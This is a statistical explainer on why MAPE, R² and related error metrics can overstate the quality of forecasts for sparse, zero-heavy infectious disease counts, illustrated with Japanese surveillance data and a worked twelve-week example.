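# Why MAPE and R² can overstate forecast quality on sparse, zero-inflated infection counts

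## What are sparse infection counts, and what do the usual error metrics compute?

Researchers who forecast infectious disease usually summarize their accuracy with one or two numbers. Two common choices are the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages the absolute errors as percentages of the observed counts, and the coefficient of determination (R²), which compares the forecast's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average observed count. Both are easiest to interpret when the counts are large and fairly steady. But many infection series consist mostly of zeros and small numbers, with an occasional outbreak. On such series, MAPE or R² can make a forecast with little or no skill look accurate.

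A series of counts is sparse when most of its values are zero or very small. Weekly disease notifications by district are typically like this. In most weeks a district reports no cases, in some weeks it reports one or two, and on rare occasions it reports dozens. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) analyses four diseases that Japanese doctors must report: syphilis, enterohemorrhagic *E. coli* infection (EHEC, a gut infection), legionellosis (a lung infection) and amebiasis (a parasitic infection of the gut). The data for each disease form a panel, which is a set of parallel time series, one for each of Japan's 47 prefectures. The figures below describe single prefecture-weeks from 2012 to 2024. The last column is calculated from the mean alone.

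| Disease | Share of zeros | Mean | Variance ÷ mean, pooled over prefectures | Largest count | Zeros in a Poisson distribution with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 45% | 2.75 | 7.9 | 99 | 6% |
| EHEC | 55% | 1.51 | 7.7 | 216 | 22% |
| Legionellosis | 59% | 0.74 | 1.6 | 40 | 48% |
| Amebiasis | 78% | 0.34 | 1.2 | 13 | 71% |

Amebiasis is the sparsest of the four, but one prefecture once had 13 cases in a week, nearly 40 times the mean. For EHEC, the largest count is more than 140 times the mean. Such counts form a heavy tail, rare but common enough to dominate averages and variances. Counts can also differ widely between regions. In *A zero-inflated endemic-epidemic model with an application to measles time series*, Lu and Meyer (2022) counted measles cases by German state in two-week periods from 2005 to 2018. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania had no cases in 340 of 364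 periods, while North Rhine-Westphalia had 304 cases in its worst period.

The share of zeros also depends on the period covered. For legionellosis, 59% of counts are zero in 2012–2024, but 73% are zero over the whole record from 1999, because annual notifications rose from 154 in 2000 to 2,428 in 2024.

### Low means, overdispersion and excess zeros

The plainest reason for many zeros is a low mean. Suppose cases turn up independently of one another at a constant average rate of $\mu$ per week. The weekly count then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a week without cases is

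$$P(Y=0)=e^{-\mu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.34$, the amebiasis mean, this comes to 0.71. Another 24% of weeks would have one case, 4% would have two, and about one week in 200 would have three or more. The rarity of the disease is therefore enough to explain 71 of the 78 percentage points of zeros. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (Rodriguez de Rivera Ortega, 2026) explains that in ecological data, too, low expected counts produce many zeros under ordinary count distributions, so the zeros alone don't justify a special model.

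A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Infection counts usually vary more than that, since one case leads to others and the risk itself goes up and down. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and their usual tool for it is the negative binomial distribution, which results from letting the Poisson rate vary at random. It has a second parameter, the size $r$. The variance is $\mu+\mu^2/r$, and the chance of a zero is

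$$P(Y=0)=\left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r}.$$

A small $r$ means a wide spread, and as $r$ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. If the mean stays fixed while the spread grows, probability moves from moderate counts towards zero and large values. With $\mu = 0.34$ and $r \approx 0.42$, the chance of a zero is 78%, which matches the share of zeros in the amebiasis counts even though the formula has no term for extra zeros. Huang therefore leaves such a term out of the model for all four panels.

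Zero inflation in the strict sense means more zeros than the count distribution for the rest of the data would produce. The standard model mixes two sources. With probability $\pi$ the count is certain to be zero; otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution $f$, which can also yield a zero. Together,

$$P(Y=0)=\pi+(1-\pi)f(0).$$

The certain zeros are called structural zeros, and the others are called sampling zeros. Lu and Meyer attribute structural zeros to people who are not at risk, because of vaccination or past infection, or because their community has no contact with the outbreak. *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) describes another kind, which persists because nobody is looking for the disease, so doctors misdiagnose the cases that do occur.

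It is hard to tell from data which of these mechanisms produced the zeros, because structural zeros push the variance above the mean (overdispersion), and overdispersion also creates extra zeros. In *Modelling excess zeros in count data*, Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2020) expect that it will often be very difficult in practice to say which model is best. They cite a comparison by Warton, who fitted both types of model to 1,672 variables from 20 ecological datasets and saw little need for explicit zero inflation. Lu and Meyer, however, found that adding zero inflation improved their probabilistic forecasts of measles.

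The models differ in the upper tail. The amebiasis figures cover roughly 32,000 prefecture-weeks. Over that many, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.34 would produce about one count of five or more. A zero-inflated Poisson distribution with the same mean and 78% zeros ($\pi$ of about 0.64) would produce just over 30, and a negative binomial with the same mean and share of zeros would produce about 140. Two models can therefore have the same mean and share of zeros but differ by a factor of four in how often they predict a cluster of five or more cases.

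To test for excess zeros, one compares the observed share of zeros with the share that a well-fitted count model implies, as *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) recommends for airline demand. The model in the last column of the table above fits poorly because it uses a single mean for 47 prefectures and 13 years. EHEC is strongly seasonal. The national count averages 203 in the peak week of the year and 10 in the lowest, or about 4.3 and 0.2 per prefecture. Poisson counts with those two means would be zero 1% and 81% of the time. Pooling the whole year therefore gives far more zeros than the overall mean implies, even if there are no structural zeros.

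Syphilis has the widest gap in the table, 45% against 6%, and its cases are spread very unevenly across prefectures. In 2022–2024, Tokyo had 26% of the notifications, while 13 prefectures each had no cases in more than a quarter of the weeks. Once Huang let the expected count depend on each prefecture's own history, a negative binomial model without zero inflation matched the observed share of zeros to within a percentage point.

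In the forecasting literature, "zero-inflated" often loosely describes any series with many zeros. This loose usage does little harm when judging an error metric, because the metric depends only on the observed counts and the forecasts. The number of zeros and the size of the rare large counts affect it in the same way, whatever mechanism produced them.

### Forecasts, horizons and baselines

Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, given the data so far. A point forecast is a single number, such as 25 dengue cases in Singapore in a certain week. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible count. In their example, 25 is the most likely count but has a probability of only 10%. A point forecast leaves out even more when counts are sparse, because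 "no cases next week" is the natural single guess whether the chance of a case is 5% or 45%, and a health department might want to act differently in those two situations.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead of the last known observation a forecast reaches. Huang issues forecasts every week for horizons of one to four weeks. The test period is the part of the data that researchers use to score the forecasts, and they should not use it to fit the model. In a rolling design such as Huang's, the researcher refits each model once a year and never trains it on counts from after the forecast date.

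An error score means little without a baseline. The simplest is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value at every horizon. Both *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) and the influenza study *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* include it. It is a point forecast, but Huang turns it into a predictive distribution by adding the spread of past changes in the same prefecture.

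### The four metrics

Write $y_t$ for the observed count in period $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the point forecast, $n$ for the number of periods in the test data and $\bar y$ for the mean of the observed counts over those periods. Then

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2},$$

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{V},$$

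where $V$ is the variance of the observed counts over the test period, that is, the average of their squared distances from $\bar y$.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight because it squares each error before averaging. Both are measured in cases. If four forecasts are each off by 1 case, the MAE and RMSE are both 1. If three are exact and the fourth is off by 4, the MAE is still 1 but the RMSE is 2.

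MAPE divides each error by the count for that period before averaging, so a forecast of 12 when 10 cases occur and a forecast of 120 when 100 occur are both 20% off. R² compares the forecast's squared error with that of always predicting the mean of the test data. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, the constant mean has 0, and anything worse than the constant is negative, with no lower limit. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) defines it this way for counts of respiratory syncytial virus. In an ordinary linear regression with an intercept, scored on the data used to fit it, R² also equals a squared correlation and cannot fall below zero, but neither property carries over to forecasts of new data.

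Suppose the observed counts are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the forecasts are 12, 18, 33 and 37. The MAE is 2.5, the RMSE is 2.55, the MAPE is 11.9% and R² is 0.95. Multiplying every count and forecast by 100 raises the MAE to 250 and the RMSE to 255 but leaves the MAPE and R² unchanged.

MAPE and R² are appealing largely because each is a single number without units, so a reader can compare results from a village with results from a capital. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) uses MAPE as its primary metric because it allows comparison between periods with very different case levels. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) makes the same choice for COVID-19 and adds that people find percentages intuitive. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting*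 cites comparison across regions and diseases as the attraction, but cautions about counts close to zero. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic datasets and benchmarks, warns more generally that conventional measures can mislead, depending on the data.

In *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, Chicco et al. (2021) argue that R² should be the standard metric for regression in every scientific field. They point out that a mean squared error of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a poor one, depending on the range of the data. An R² of 0.8, they argue, indicates a very good model whatever the range, so one can compare a study that scores depression from 0 to 100 with another that scores it from 0 to 10. They are right about mean squared error, but their claim about R² assumes that predicting the constant mean is a worthwhile baseline,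 which is far from obvious for an epidemic. The paper also notes that R² ranks models in the same order as RMSE on a fixed test set, because the denominator of R² is the same for every model. Within one test set, R² therefore provides a unitless scale but no new information about which forecast is better.

### A twelve-week example

The formulas are easy to check by hand on a small invented series, in which one district reports 12 cases in 12 weeks. The table lists the weekly counts alongside three one-week-ahead forecasts, and the test period is all 12 weeks.

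| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The series has a mean of 1, with no cases in eight of the 12 weeks and two thirds of all cases in week 12. That outbreak raised the variance to 4.8, nearly five times the mean, so the series is overdispersed as well as sparse. It offers no real evidence of structural zeros, however. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 would give only four or five zeros in 12 weeks, but the outbreak also raised the mean. Without week 12, the mean is 0.36, and a Poisson distribution with that mean gives between seven and eight zeros in 11 weeks, about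 what the district had.

"Always 0" is based only on the fact that most weeks have no cases. "Always 1" equals the mean of the test data, which a forecaster in week 1 could not have known. Persistence copies the previous week's count, so it predicts each small cluster one week late. It starts at 0 because the district had no cases in the week before the series begins. For week 12, when eight people fall ill, the three forecasts are 0, 1 and 0.

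## What happens to percentage error when the observed count is zero or very small?

MAPE divides each week's error by that week's count, so it can't be calculated properly when a count is zero. The count is zero in eight of the example's twelve weeks. In those weeks, "Always 1" is off by one case, so its percentage error is 1/0, which is infinite. "Always 0" is exactly right, but its percentage error is 0/0, which is undefined. As a result, none of the three forecasts has a usable MAPE. Even in a test period of 1,000 weeks, a single zero would make MAPE unusable.

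Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that several standard accuracy measures gave infinite or undefined values on everyday series such as the monthly sales of a lubricant, and they stressed that such data are not unusual. Zeros are common in epidemic data too. Of the 40 datasets in *EpiCastBench*, 38 contain zeros, and in 16 of them at least a fifth of all counts are zero. Hyndman and Koehler's proposed remedy, MASE, divides by the typical error of a persistence forecast instead of by the counts.

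Percentage error is undefined when the observed count is zero, so researchers sometimes have to design studies around it. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine artificial processes. They kept eight of the processes well above zero so that percentage errors would be defined, which meant adjusting the settings of two. The ninth imitates a product that sells in only 30% of periods. The chance that a 12-period test window from this process contains no zero is $0.3^{12}$, about one in two million. MAPE therefore can't be used to rank the methods on the one process that resembles sparse infection counts.

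### Small counts and the noise floor

Small errors become large percentages when the observed count is just above zero. An error of one case is 100% of a count of 1, 50% of a count of 2 and 1% of a count of 100. MAPE gives these percentages equal weight when it averages them.

Suppose the case counts over four weeks are 1, 1, 1 and 100. One forecaster predicts 3, 3, 3 and 100, which gets the outbreak exactly right but is two cases too high in each quiet week. Another predicts 1, 1, 1 and 0, which misses the outbreak. The first forecaster has a MAPE of 150% and the second has a MAPE of 25%, although their total errors are 6 cases and 100 cases. On sparse data, MAPE can therefore make a very good forecast look terrible, as well as making a bad one look better than it is.

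In a research poster on product demand, *How to Measure the Quality of Demand Forecasts Efficiently*, Davydenko (2010) notes that dividing by a low value gives extreme percentages, but the errors behind them may be harmless. In a real case from the poster, managers adjusted a statistical model's forecasts by hand. MAPE rose from 34.5% to 37.2%, even with the most extreme 2% of values trimmed, so the adjustments seemed to have made the forecasts worse. But the median percentage error fell from 25.0% to 20.0%, and a measure based on ratios of mean absolute errors showed a 10% improvement.

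Part of any percentage error is also pure chance. Someone who knew the exact risk of infection in a district still couldn't say whether next week would bring one case or three. Suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the forecaster always predicts $\mu$, and the evaluator leaves out the weeks with no cases. The expected MAPE is then

$$\text{noise floor}=\frac{100\%}{1-e^{-\mu}}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{|k-\mu|}{k}\cdot\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{k}}{k!}.$$

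With a mean of 2, for example, 27% of weeks have one case, and in those weeks the forecast is 100% off. Another 27% have two cases and an error of zero. Weeks with three cases (18%) have an error of 33%, weeks with four (9%) have an error of 50%, and so on. Multiplying each error by its share of weeks and adding the results gives 0.41, and dividing that by the 86% of weeks that have any cases gives an average error of 47%.

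| True mean, also the forecast | 0.34 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected MAPE, zero weeks left out | 69% | 23% | 47% | 51% | 31% | 8% | 2.5% |

The forecaster is equally well informed in every column. MAPE dips at a mean of 1 only because a forecast of 1 happens to match the most common non-zero count exactly. The floor is higher at a mean of 5 than at 2 because a week with a single case then produces a 400% error. In a district that averages five cases a week, a forecaster who knew the risk perfectly would have a MAPE of roughly 50%. In a city with 100 cases a week, the same MAPE would be six times the floor.

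This figure isn't quite a floor, because MAPE favours low forecasts and a forecaster can get somewhat below it by deliberately predicting too few cases. Infection counts also usually vary more than Poisson counts do, which raises the figure a good deal at high means. For a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a size $r$ of 10, it is about 30%, compared with 8% for a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

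Division by zero and small denominators are not a problem when counts are large. *Time-Series Analysis and Age-Stratified Forecasting of Diarrheal Disease in Rwanda* uses MAPE for monthly cases in two age groups, and the lowest count in either group over 11 years is 9,510. At that count, a difference of one case changes the percentage error by about 0.01 percentage points, so MAPE is a reasonable measure of error size for such data.

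### Leaving out the zero weeks or changing the denominator

Calculating MAPE for sparse counts requires a rule for handling zeros. Several are in use, and the table applies five of them to the twelve-week example.

| Rule for the zero weeks | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Add 1 to every denominator | 21% | 76% | 55% |
| Divide by 1 where the count is 0 | 33% | 78% | 67% |
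| Change the count itself from 0 to 1 | 100% | 11% | 83% |
| Divide by a tiny constant where the count is 0 | 33% | 3 × 10¹⁷% | 1.5 × 10¹⁷% |

The percentage error of "Always 1" ranges from 11% to an 18-digit number depending on the rule, even though the forecasts and weeks are the same. "Always 1" ranks best of the three forecasts under two of the rules and worst under the other three.

Leaving out the zero weeks is the simplest rule, and it reduces the test from twelve weeks to four. "Always 1" is exactly right in two of them, 50% off in week 7 and 88% off in week 12, for a MAPE of 34%. If the forecaster had predicted 50 cases in each of the other eight weeks, the MAPE would still be 34%, while the MAE would rise from 1.3 to 34 cases. The rule hides false alarms, and a sparser series has more weeks in which they can go unnoticed. For amebiasis in Japan, it would discard 78% of the data.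 A health department also can't apply the rule in advance, because it doesn't know which weeks will have no cases.

Kim and Heo (2025), in *Spatio-temporal time series forecasting with trap catch data of oriental fruit moth*, followed this rule with insects instead of infections. They forecast the average number of moths per trap in three Korean provinces, on nine dates a year, and computed MAPE after removing the observed zeros. They don't say how many they removed. For 2025, the held-out test year, their two models had MAPEs between 64% and 142% and R² between −0.19 and 0.53.

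In this case, the small values seem to have raised the MAPE more than the missing zeros lowered it. For the province of Chungcheongbuk, the Prophet model predicted 25.1 moths per trap in early May, the peak of the season, and the traps caught 24.3, an error of 3%. Yet the model's MAPE for the year was 66%, so its errors on the other dates must have averaged more than 66%. Some of that error was a real failure to predict a rise in September. But the catches are averages and can fall below 1, and at an average of 0.2 moths, being off by a single moth would be an error of 500%. The 66% is therefore of very little use to a grower who needs to know about the May peak.

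A second approach keeps all the weeks and adds 1 to each count in the denominator. "Always 0" then scores 21%, although it misses all 12 cases. It is exactly right in eight weeks, and its error is 50% for missing one case, 67% for missing two and 89% for missing eight. Its score improves as the number of zeros increases. On the amebiasis counts, a forecast of zero cases for every place and time period would score below 22%.

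The choice of 1 is also arbitrary, and a larger constant gives a lower MAPE for the same forecasts. Adding 10 instead reduces the score of "always 0" in the example from 21% to 7%, and that of "always 1" from 76% to 11%.

A milder variant divides by 1 where the count is zero and leaves positive counts unchanged. *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (2025), which forecasts the number of aggressive episodes in a time window, does this by dividing by the larger of the count and 1. The error in a zero week is then the number of cases forecast, times 100%. This is easy to understand, but the result mixes absolute errors in cases, from eight of the twelve weeks, with percentage errors from the other four.

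The phrase "we replaced zeros by 1" can describe two different calculations. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* specifies this replacement for its Cyprus forecasts, though its test periods contained no zeros. If the replacement applies only to the denominator, a forecast of "always 1" scores 78% in the example. If it applies to the observation itself, a forecast of 1 has no error in a week with zero cases, and the score is 11%.

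Much software uses the last rule in the table by default. In scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for machine learning, *mean_absolute_percentage_error* returns a very large number instead of infinity when an observed value is zero. Its documentation gives an example with four observations, one of them zero. The forecast for the zero is 0.1, the other forecasts are close, and the result is 112,589,990,684,262.48. To produce this result, the function must have divided the 0.1 by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The result is a ratio, which must be multiplied by 100 to give a percentage. TorchMetrics has an equivalent function for neural networks, and its documentation cites scikit-learn as the source of the constant it substitutes for zero.

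A score of 112 trillion is obviously not a measure of accuracy, so in a way this rule is the least likely to mislead readers. It is dangerous when models are compared automatically. "Always 0" has an error of exactly 0 in the zero weeks, so the tiny denominator doesn't inflate its score, which is an ordinary-looking 33%. A forecast that got every outbreak right but predicted 0.1 cases in one of the quiet weeks would score in the quadrillions of percent. A program that tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE would choose "always 0" over it.

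Rescaling MAPE afterwards doesn't remove the distortion caused by near-zero counts. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, a study of COVID-19 in Ontario published in 2026, converts the MAPEs within each period so that the best model configuration gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It acknowledges that both the original and the converted values can be unstable near zero counts. If one configuration scores 5,000% because of a near-zero count and the rest score between 10% and 60%, the conversion puts the rest between 0 and about 0.01.

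### Symmetric MAPE

Other repairs replace the formula altogether. The best known is symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the observed count and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y_t-\hat y_t|}{y_t+\hat y_t}.$$

With symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), no term can exceed 200%, and a zero count causes division by zero only if the forecast is also zero. For this reason, *Comparative Performance of Mechanistic, Statistical, and Hybrid Models of Forecasting Dengue Fever*, a study of Somalia, recommends sMAPE for values at or near zero. *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* prefers it to MAPE because case counts often fall to low levels at the end of an epidemic wave.

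When counts are sparse and forecasts are whole numbers, the most common outcome is that the forecast and the observed count are both zero. The evaluator has to decide what value to give 0/0, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the forecasts. This table shows symmetric MAPE for the twelve weeks under both conventions, alongside two other measures that the next part explains.

| Measure | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Persistence |
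|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, counting 0/0 as 0 | 67% | 152% | 117% |
| sMAPE, leaving 0/0 out | 200% | 152% | 200% |
| MAAPE, counting 0/0 as 0 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| MAAPE, leaving 0/0 out | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Weighted MAPE | 100% | 133% | 133% |

If 0/0 counts as a perfect forecast, "always 0" has an sMAPE of 67%, the lowest of the three. If the evaluator leaves out the 0/0 weeks, it scores 200%, the worst possible. The graph-based transformer study divides by the sum of the count and the forecast instead of their average, which halves every value, and adds a small constant to the denominator, which turns 0/0 into 0. Under that version, "always 0" scores 33%. Published sMAPEs can therefore differ this much for the same forecast of the same data.

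*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, calls for an explicit convention for 0/0 and a report of which data are affected by undefined denominators, rather than silently substituting a value. *EpiCastBench* left out sMAPE for its Malaysian dengue dataset because zeros in the test period made the measure unstable. Only 17% of the counts in that dataset are zero, compared with 75% in the collection's data on COVID-19 in China, so the overall share of zeros is a poor guide to whether sMAPE will work in a particular test period.

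Even with 0/0 defined, sMAPE has a serious defect: when the observed count is zero, any forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it is 0.01 cases or 1,000. This penalizes forecasters who report an expected value, since the expected number of cases is practically never exactly zero. On the amebiasis counts, any forecast that is always above zero, however good, would have an sMAPE of at least 156%, because 78% of the weeks have a count of zero and would each score 200%. Forecasting zero every week would score 44% if 0/0 is counted as 0.

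Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) compared MAPE with sMAPE in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* and preferred MAPE. They noted that sMAPE isn't symmetric in the way most people would expect. If 10 cases occur, forecasts of 5 and 15 both have a MAPE of 50%, but their sMAPEs are 67% and 40%, so sMAPE penalises the overestimate less. They also liked that MAPE has no upper limit, because this makes wild overestimates stand out, whereas a forecast three times too high has an sMAPE of only 100%. They rejected the complaint that MAPE favours low forecasts, since it penalises errors of the same size equally in either direction.

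They are right about sMAPE, but their defence of MAPE holds only when the count is known, and a forecaster doesn't know it. The error from predicting too few cases can't exceed 100%, while the error from predicting too many has no limit, so a forecaster who is unsure of the count can expect a lower MAPE by predicting low. Their argument also doesn't address zero counts, for which they proposed a "corrected" MAPE that divides by a small value, possibly the lowest non-zero count in the data. In the twelve-week example that value is 1, so the correction is the same as the third rule in the earlier table, which gives 33% for "always 0" and 78% for "always 1".

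These problems had little effect in their own test, on influenza-like illness in ten US regions in 2013–14. Six versions of an epidemic model had average errors of roughly 200 to 320 cases a week and MAPEs of 21% to 39%, which implies typical counts in the high hundreds. They suggested sorting forecasting methods into four groups, with boundaries at a MAPE of 50%, 100% and 200%. An ARIMA model (a standard statistical method for time series) had a MAPE of 77%, which put it in the second group, and its curve did look much worse than the others. With sparse counts, the same boundaries would give odd results. A forecaster who knew the true mean of a Poisson series with five cases a week would just miss the top group. The "always 1" forecast would easily get into it if the evaluator left out the zero weeks.

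### The arctangent version and weighted MAPE

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed a measure specifically for series with many zeros. They start from a right-angled triangle whose base is the observed value and whose height is the size of the error. The ordinary percentage error is the slope of the third side, and it goes to infinity as the base shrinks to nothing. The angle of that side, however, can't exceed a right angle. Their mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) averages the angles:

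$$\text{MAAPE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\arctan\left|\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

Each error's contribution to MAAPE lies between 0 and π/2, or about 1.57. For small errors, the arctangent is almost equal to the error itself, so a 10% error contributes 0.0997 and MAAPE behaves like MAPE. Extreme percentages lose most of their influence, as intended. An 800% error contributes 1.45, less than twice the 0.79 from a 100% error.

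At an observed zero, MAAPE has the same defects as sMAPE. A forecast of 0 still gives 0/0, and any other forecast gets the maximum error of 1.57. Because MAAPE also caps large errors, it can penalize missing an outbreak less than slightly overforecasting a week without cases. Forecasting no cases in week 12, when eight people fall ill, gives an error of 0.79, while forecasting a hundredth of a case in a week without any gives twice that. "Always 0" therefore scores best of the three in the example under either convention. Kim and Kim's method does stop division by zero from ruining the average, as they intended, but a health department would hardly agree with how it weights these errors.

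Weighted MAPE avoids most of these difficulties by adding first and dividing afterwards. It is the total error over the test period divided by the total number of cases, which is the same as the MAE divided by the mean count:

$$\text{weighted MAPE}=100\%\times\frac{\sum_t|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sum_t y_t}.$$

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* uses weighted MAPE because it is more robust when some observations are zero or close to it. An error of one case adds the same amount to the score in every week, so weeks with zero observed cases need no special rule. In the earlier example, the forecaster who predicted 3, 3, 3 and 100 gets 6% instead of 150%, and the one who missed the outbreak gets 97% instead of 25%. If "always 1" had predicted 50 in each of the eight zero weeks, the false alarms would have raised its weighted MAPE to 3,400%.

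Weighted MAPE also has a natural reference point of 100%, the score from always predicting zero on any series with at least one case, because the total error then equals the total number of cases. A score above 100% therefore means more total error than always predicting zero. Here, "always 1" and persistence both score 133%. Their higher error doesn't make "always 0" a useful forecast, because weighted MAPE, like absolute error, favors low forecasts on skewed data.

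The measure can still fail, but only if the whole test period has no cases. That could easily happen in a one-year test period with data as sparse as the measles counts for Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

When forecasts cover several regions, weighted MAPE can be computed either by pooling all errors and cases before dividing or by calculating it for each region and averaging the results. *Phorecaster365* warns that these are different statistics. Suppose a city has 100 cases and a total error of 20, while a village has 2 cases and a total error of 3. The pooled figure is 23/102, or 23%, but the average of the regional figures, 20% and 150%, is 85%. The pooled figure almost entirely reflects the city, whereas the average gives the village's error of 3 more weight than the city's error of 20. Judging forecasts for small places therefore requires a separate figure for each region, along with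 its number of cases.

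## Which forecasts earn the best MAPE or mean absolute error?

If a forecaster knows the exact probability of every possible count next week but has to report a single number, the best number depends on the metric. The mean of the distribution gives the lowest expected squared error, and so the lowest RMSE, while the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. A third number, usually lower still, gives the lowest expected MAPE. *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) makes this point in a commentary on a forecasting competition.

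In this example, a district averages five cases a week, with counts that follow a negative binomial distribution of size 1. One week in six has no cases, and MAPE leaves those weeks out. The table shows the expected scores of four forecasters who each predict the same number every week.

| Forecast every week | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, zero weeks left out | 100% | **62%** | 73% | 116% |
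| MAE | 5.00 | 3.94 | **3.79** | 4.02 |
| RMSE | 7.42 | 6.24 | 5.83 | **5.48** |

Forecasting the true mean of 5 gives the best RMSE, but its MAPE is worse than that of "always 0". A forecast of 2 has the best MAPE, though on average it misses three of every five cases. Each forecast is the same every week, so none can distinguish a bad week from a good one, and their scores differ only because of how well each constant suits the metric.

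### Why the best MAPE forecast is low

The median of the predicted distribution minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a forecast from 2 cases to 3 reduces the error by one case if the count turns out to be 3 or more, and increases it by one case otherwise. The change therefore lowers the expected error only if the chance of 3 or more is above one half. The same rule applies to each further increase, so the forecaster should stop at the median.

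Under MAPE, raising a forecast from four cases to five adds 100 percentage points to the error in a week with one case but removes only 10 in a week with ten, so low counts influence the best forecast more than high counts do.

To see exactly how much harder, let $f(y)$ be the probability of a count $y$, with $y$ at least 1, and let $x$ be the forecast. The expected percentage error, as a fraction, is

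$$\sum_{y\ge1}\frac{|y-x|}{y}\,f(y)=c\sum_{y\ge1}|y-x|\,g(y),\qquad g(y)=\frac{f(y)}{c\,y},\qquad c=\sum_{y\ge1}\frac{f(y)}{y}.$$

The constant $c$ makes the new weights $g(y)$ add up to 1 and doesn't depend on the forecast. The rest of the right-hand side is an ordinary expected absolute error, computed as if the counts followed $g$ instead of $f$. The best forecast is therefore the median of $g$, which is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome's size. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) derives this from a general theorem about weighted error measures and calls the result the median of order −1.

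A fair die makes a good test because its probabilities are known. The average roll is 3.5. Dividing each face's probability by its value gives relative weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The 1 has 41% of the total weight, and the 1 and 2 together have 61%, so the reweighted median is 2. *Error measures*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, gives expected MAPEs of 52% for always forecasting 2, 61% for 3, 71% for 3.5 and 81% for 4. Always forecasting 1 gives 59%, which is also lower than the MAPE for forecasting the true average. The example comes from a 2011 article by Kolassa and Martin. SAS, a statistical software company, warned on its blog that year that forecasters whose only objective is a low MAPE will deliberately forecast too low, and the firm will run out of stock.

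Dividing the absolute error by the forecast instead of the outcome reverses the bias. Each face of the die then has a weight proportional to its value, so the best forecast is 5.

Poisson counts behave like the die. With a mean of 2 and the zero weeks left out, forecasting the true mean gives an expected MAPE of 47%, the noise floor calculated earlier, while always forecasting 1 gives about 42%. After the reweighting, weeks with a single case carry 54% of the weight, so the weighted median is 1, although the remaining weeks average 2.3 cases.

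The consequences are worst when the coming week could be either quiet or an outbreak. Suppose it will bring either 1 case or 10. Forecasting 10 minimizes expected absolute error once the probability of an outbreak exceeds 50%, but it minimizes expected MAPE only once that probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If a model correctly estimated an 85% chance of 10 cases, it would still get its best expected MAPE by forecasting 1.

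### "Always 0" under absolute error

MAE gives an error of one case the same weight whether the week's count is small or large. But the constant forecast with the lowest MAE is the median count, so when more than half the counts are zero, the best constant forecast by MAE is zero every week.

In the twelve-week example, with zeros in eight weeks, the scores are as follows.

| | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Persistence |
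|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
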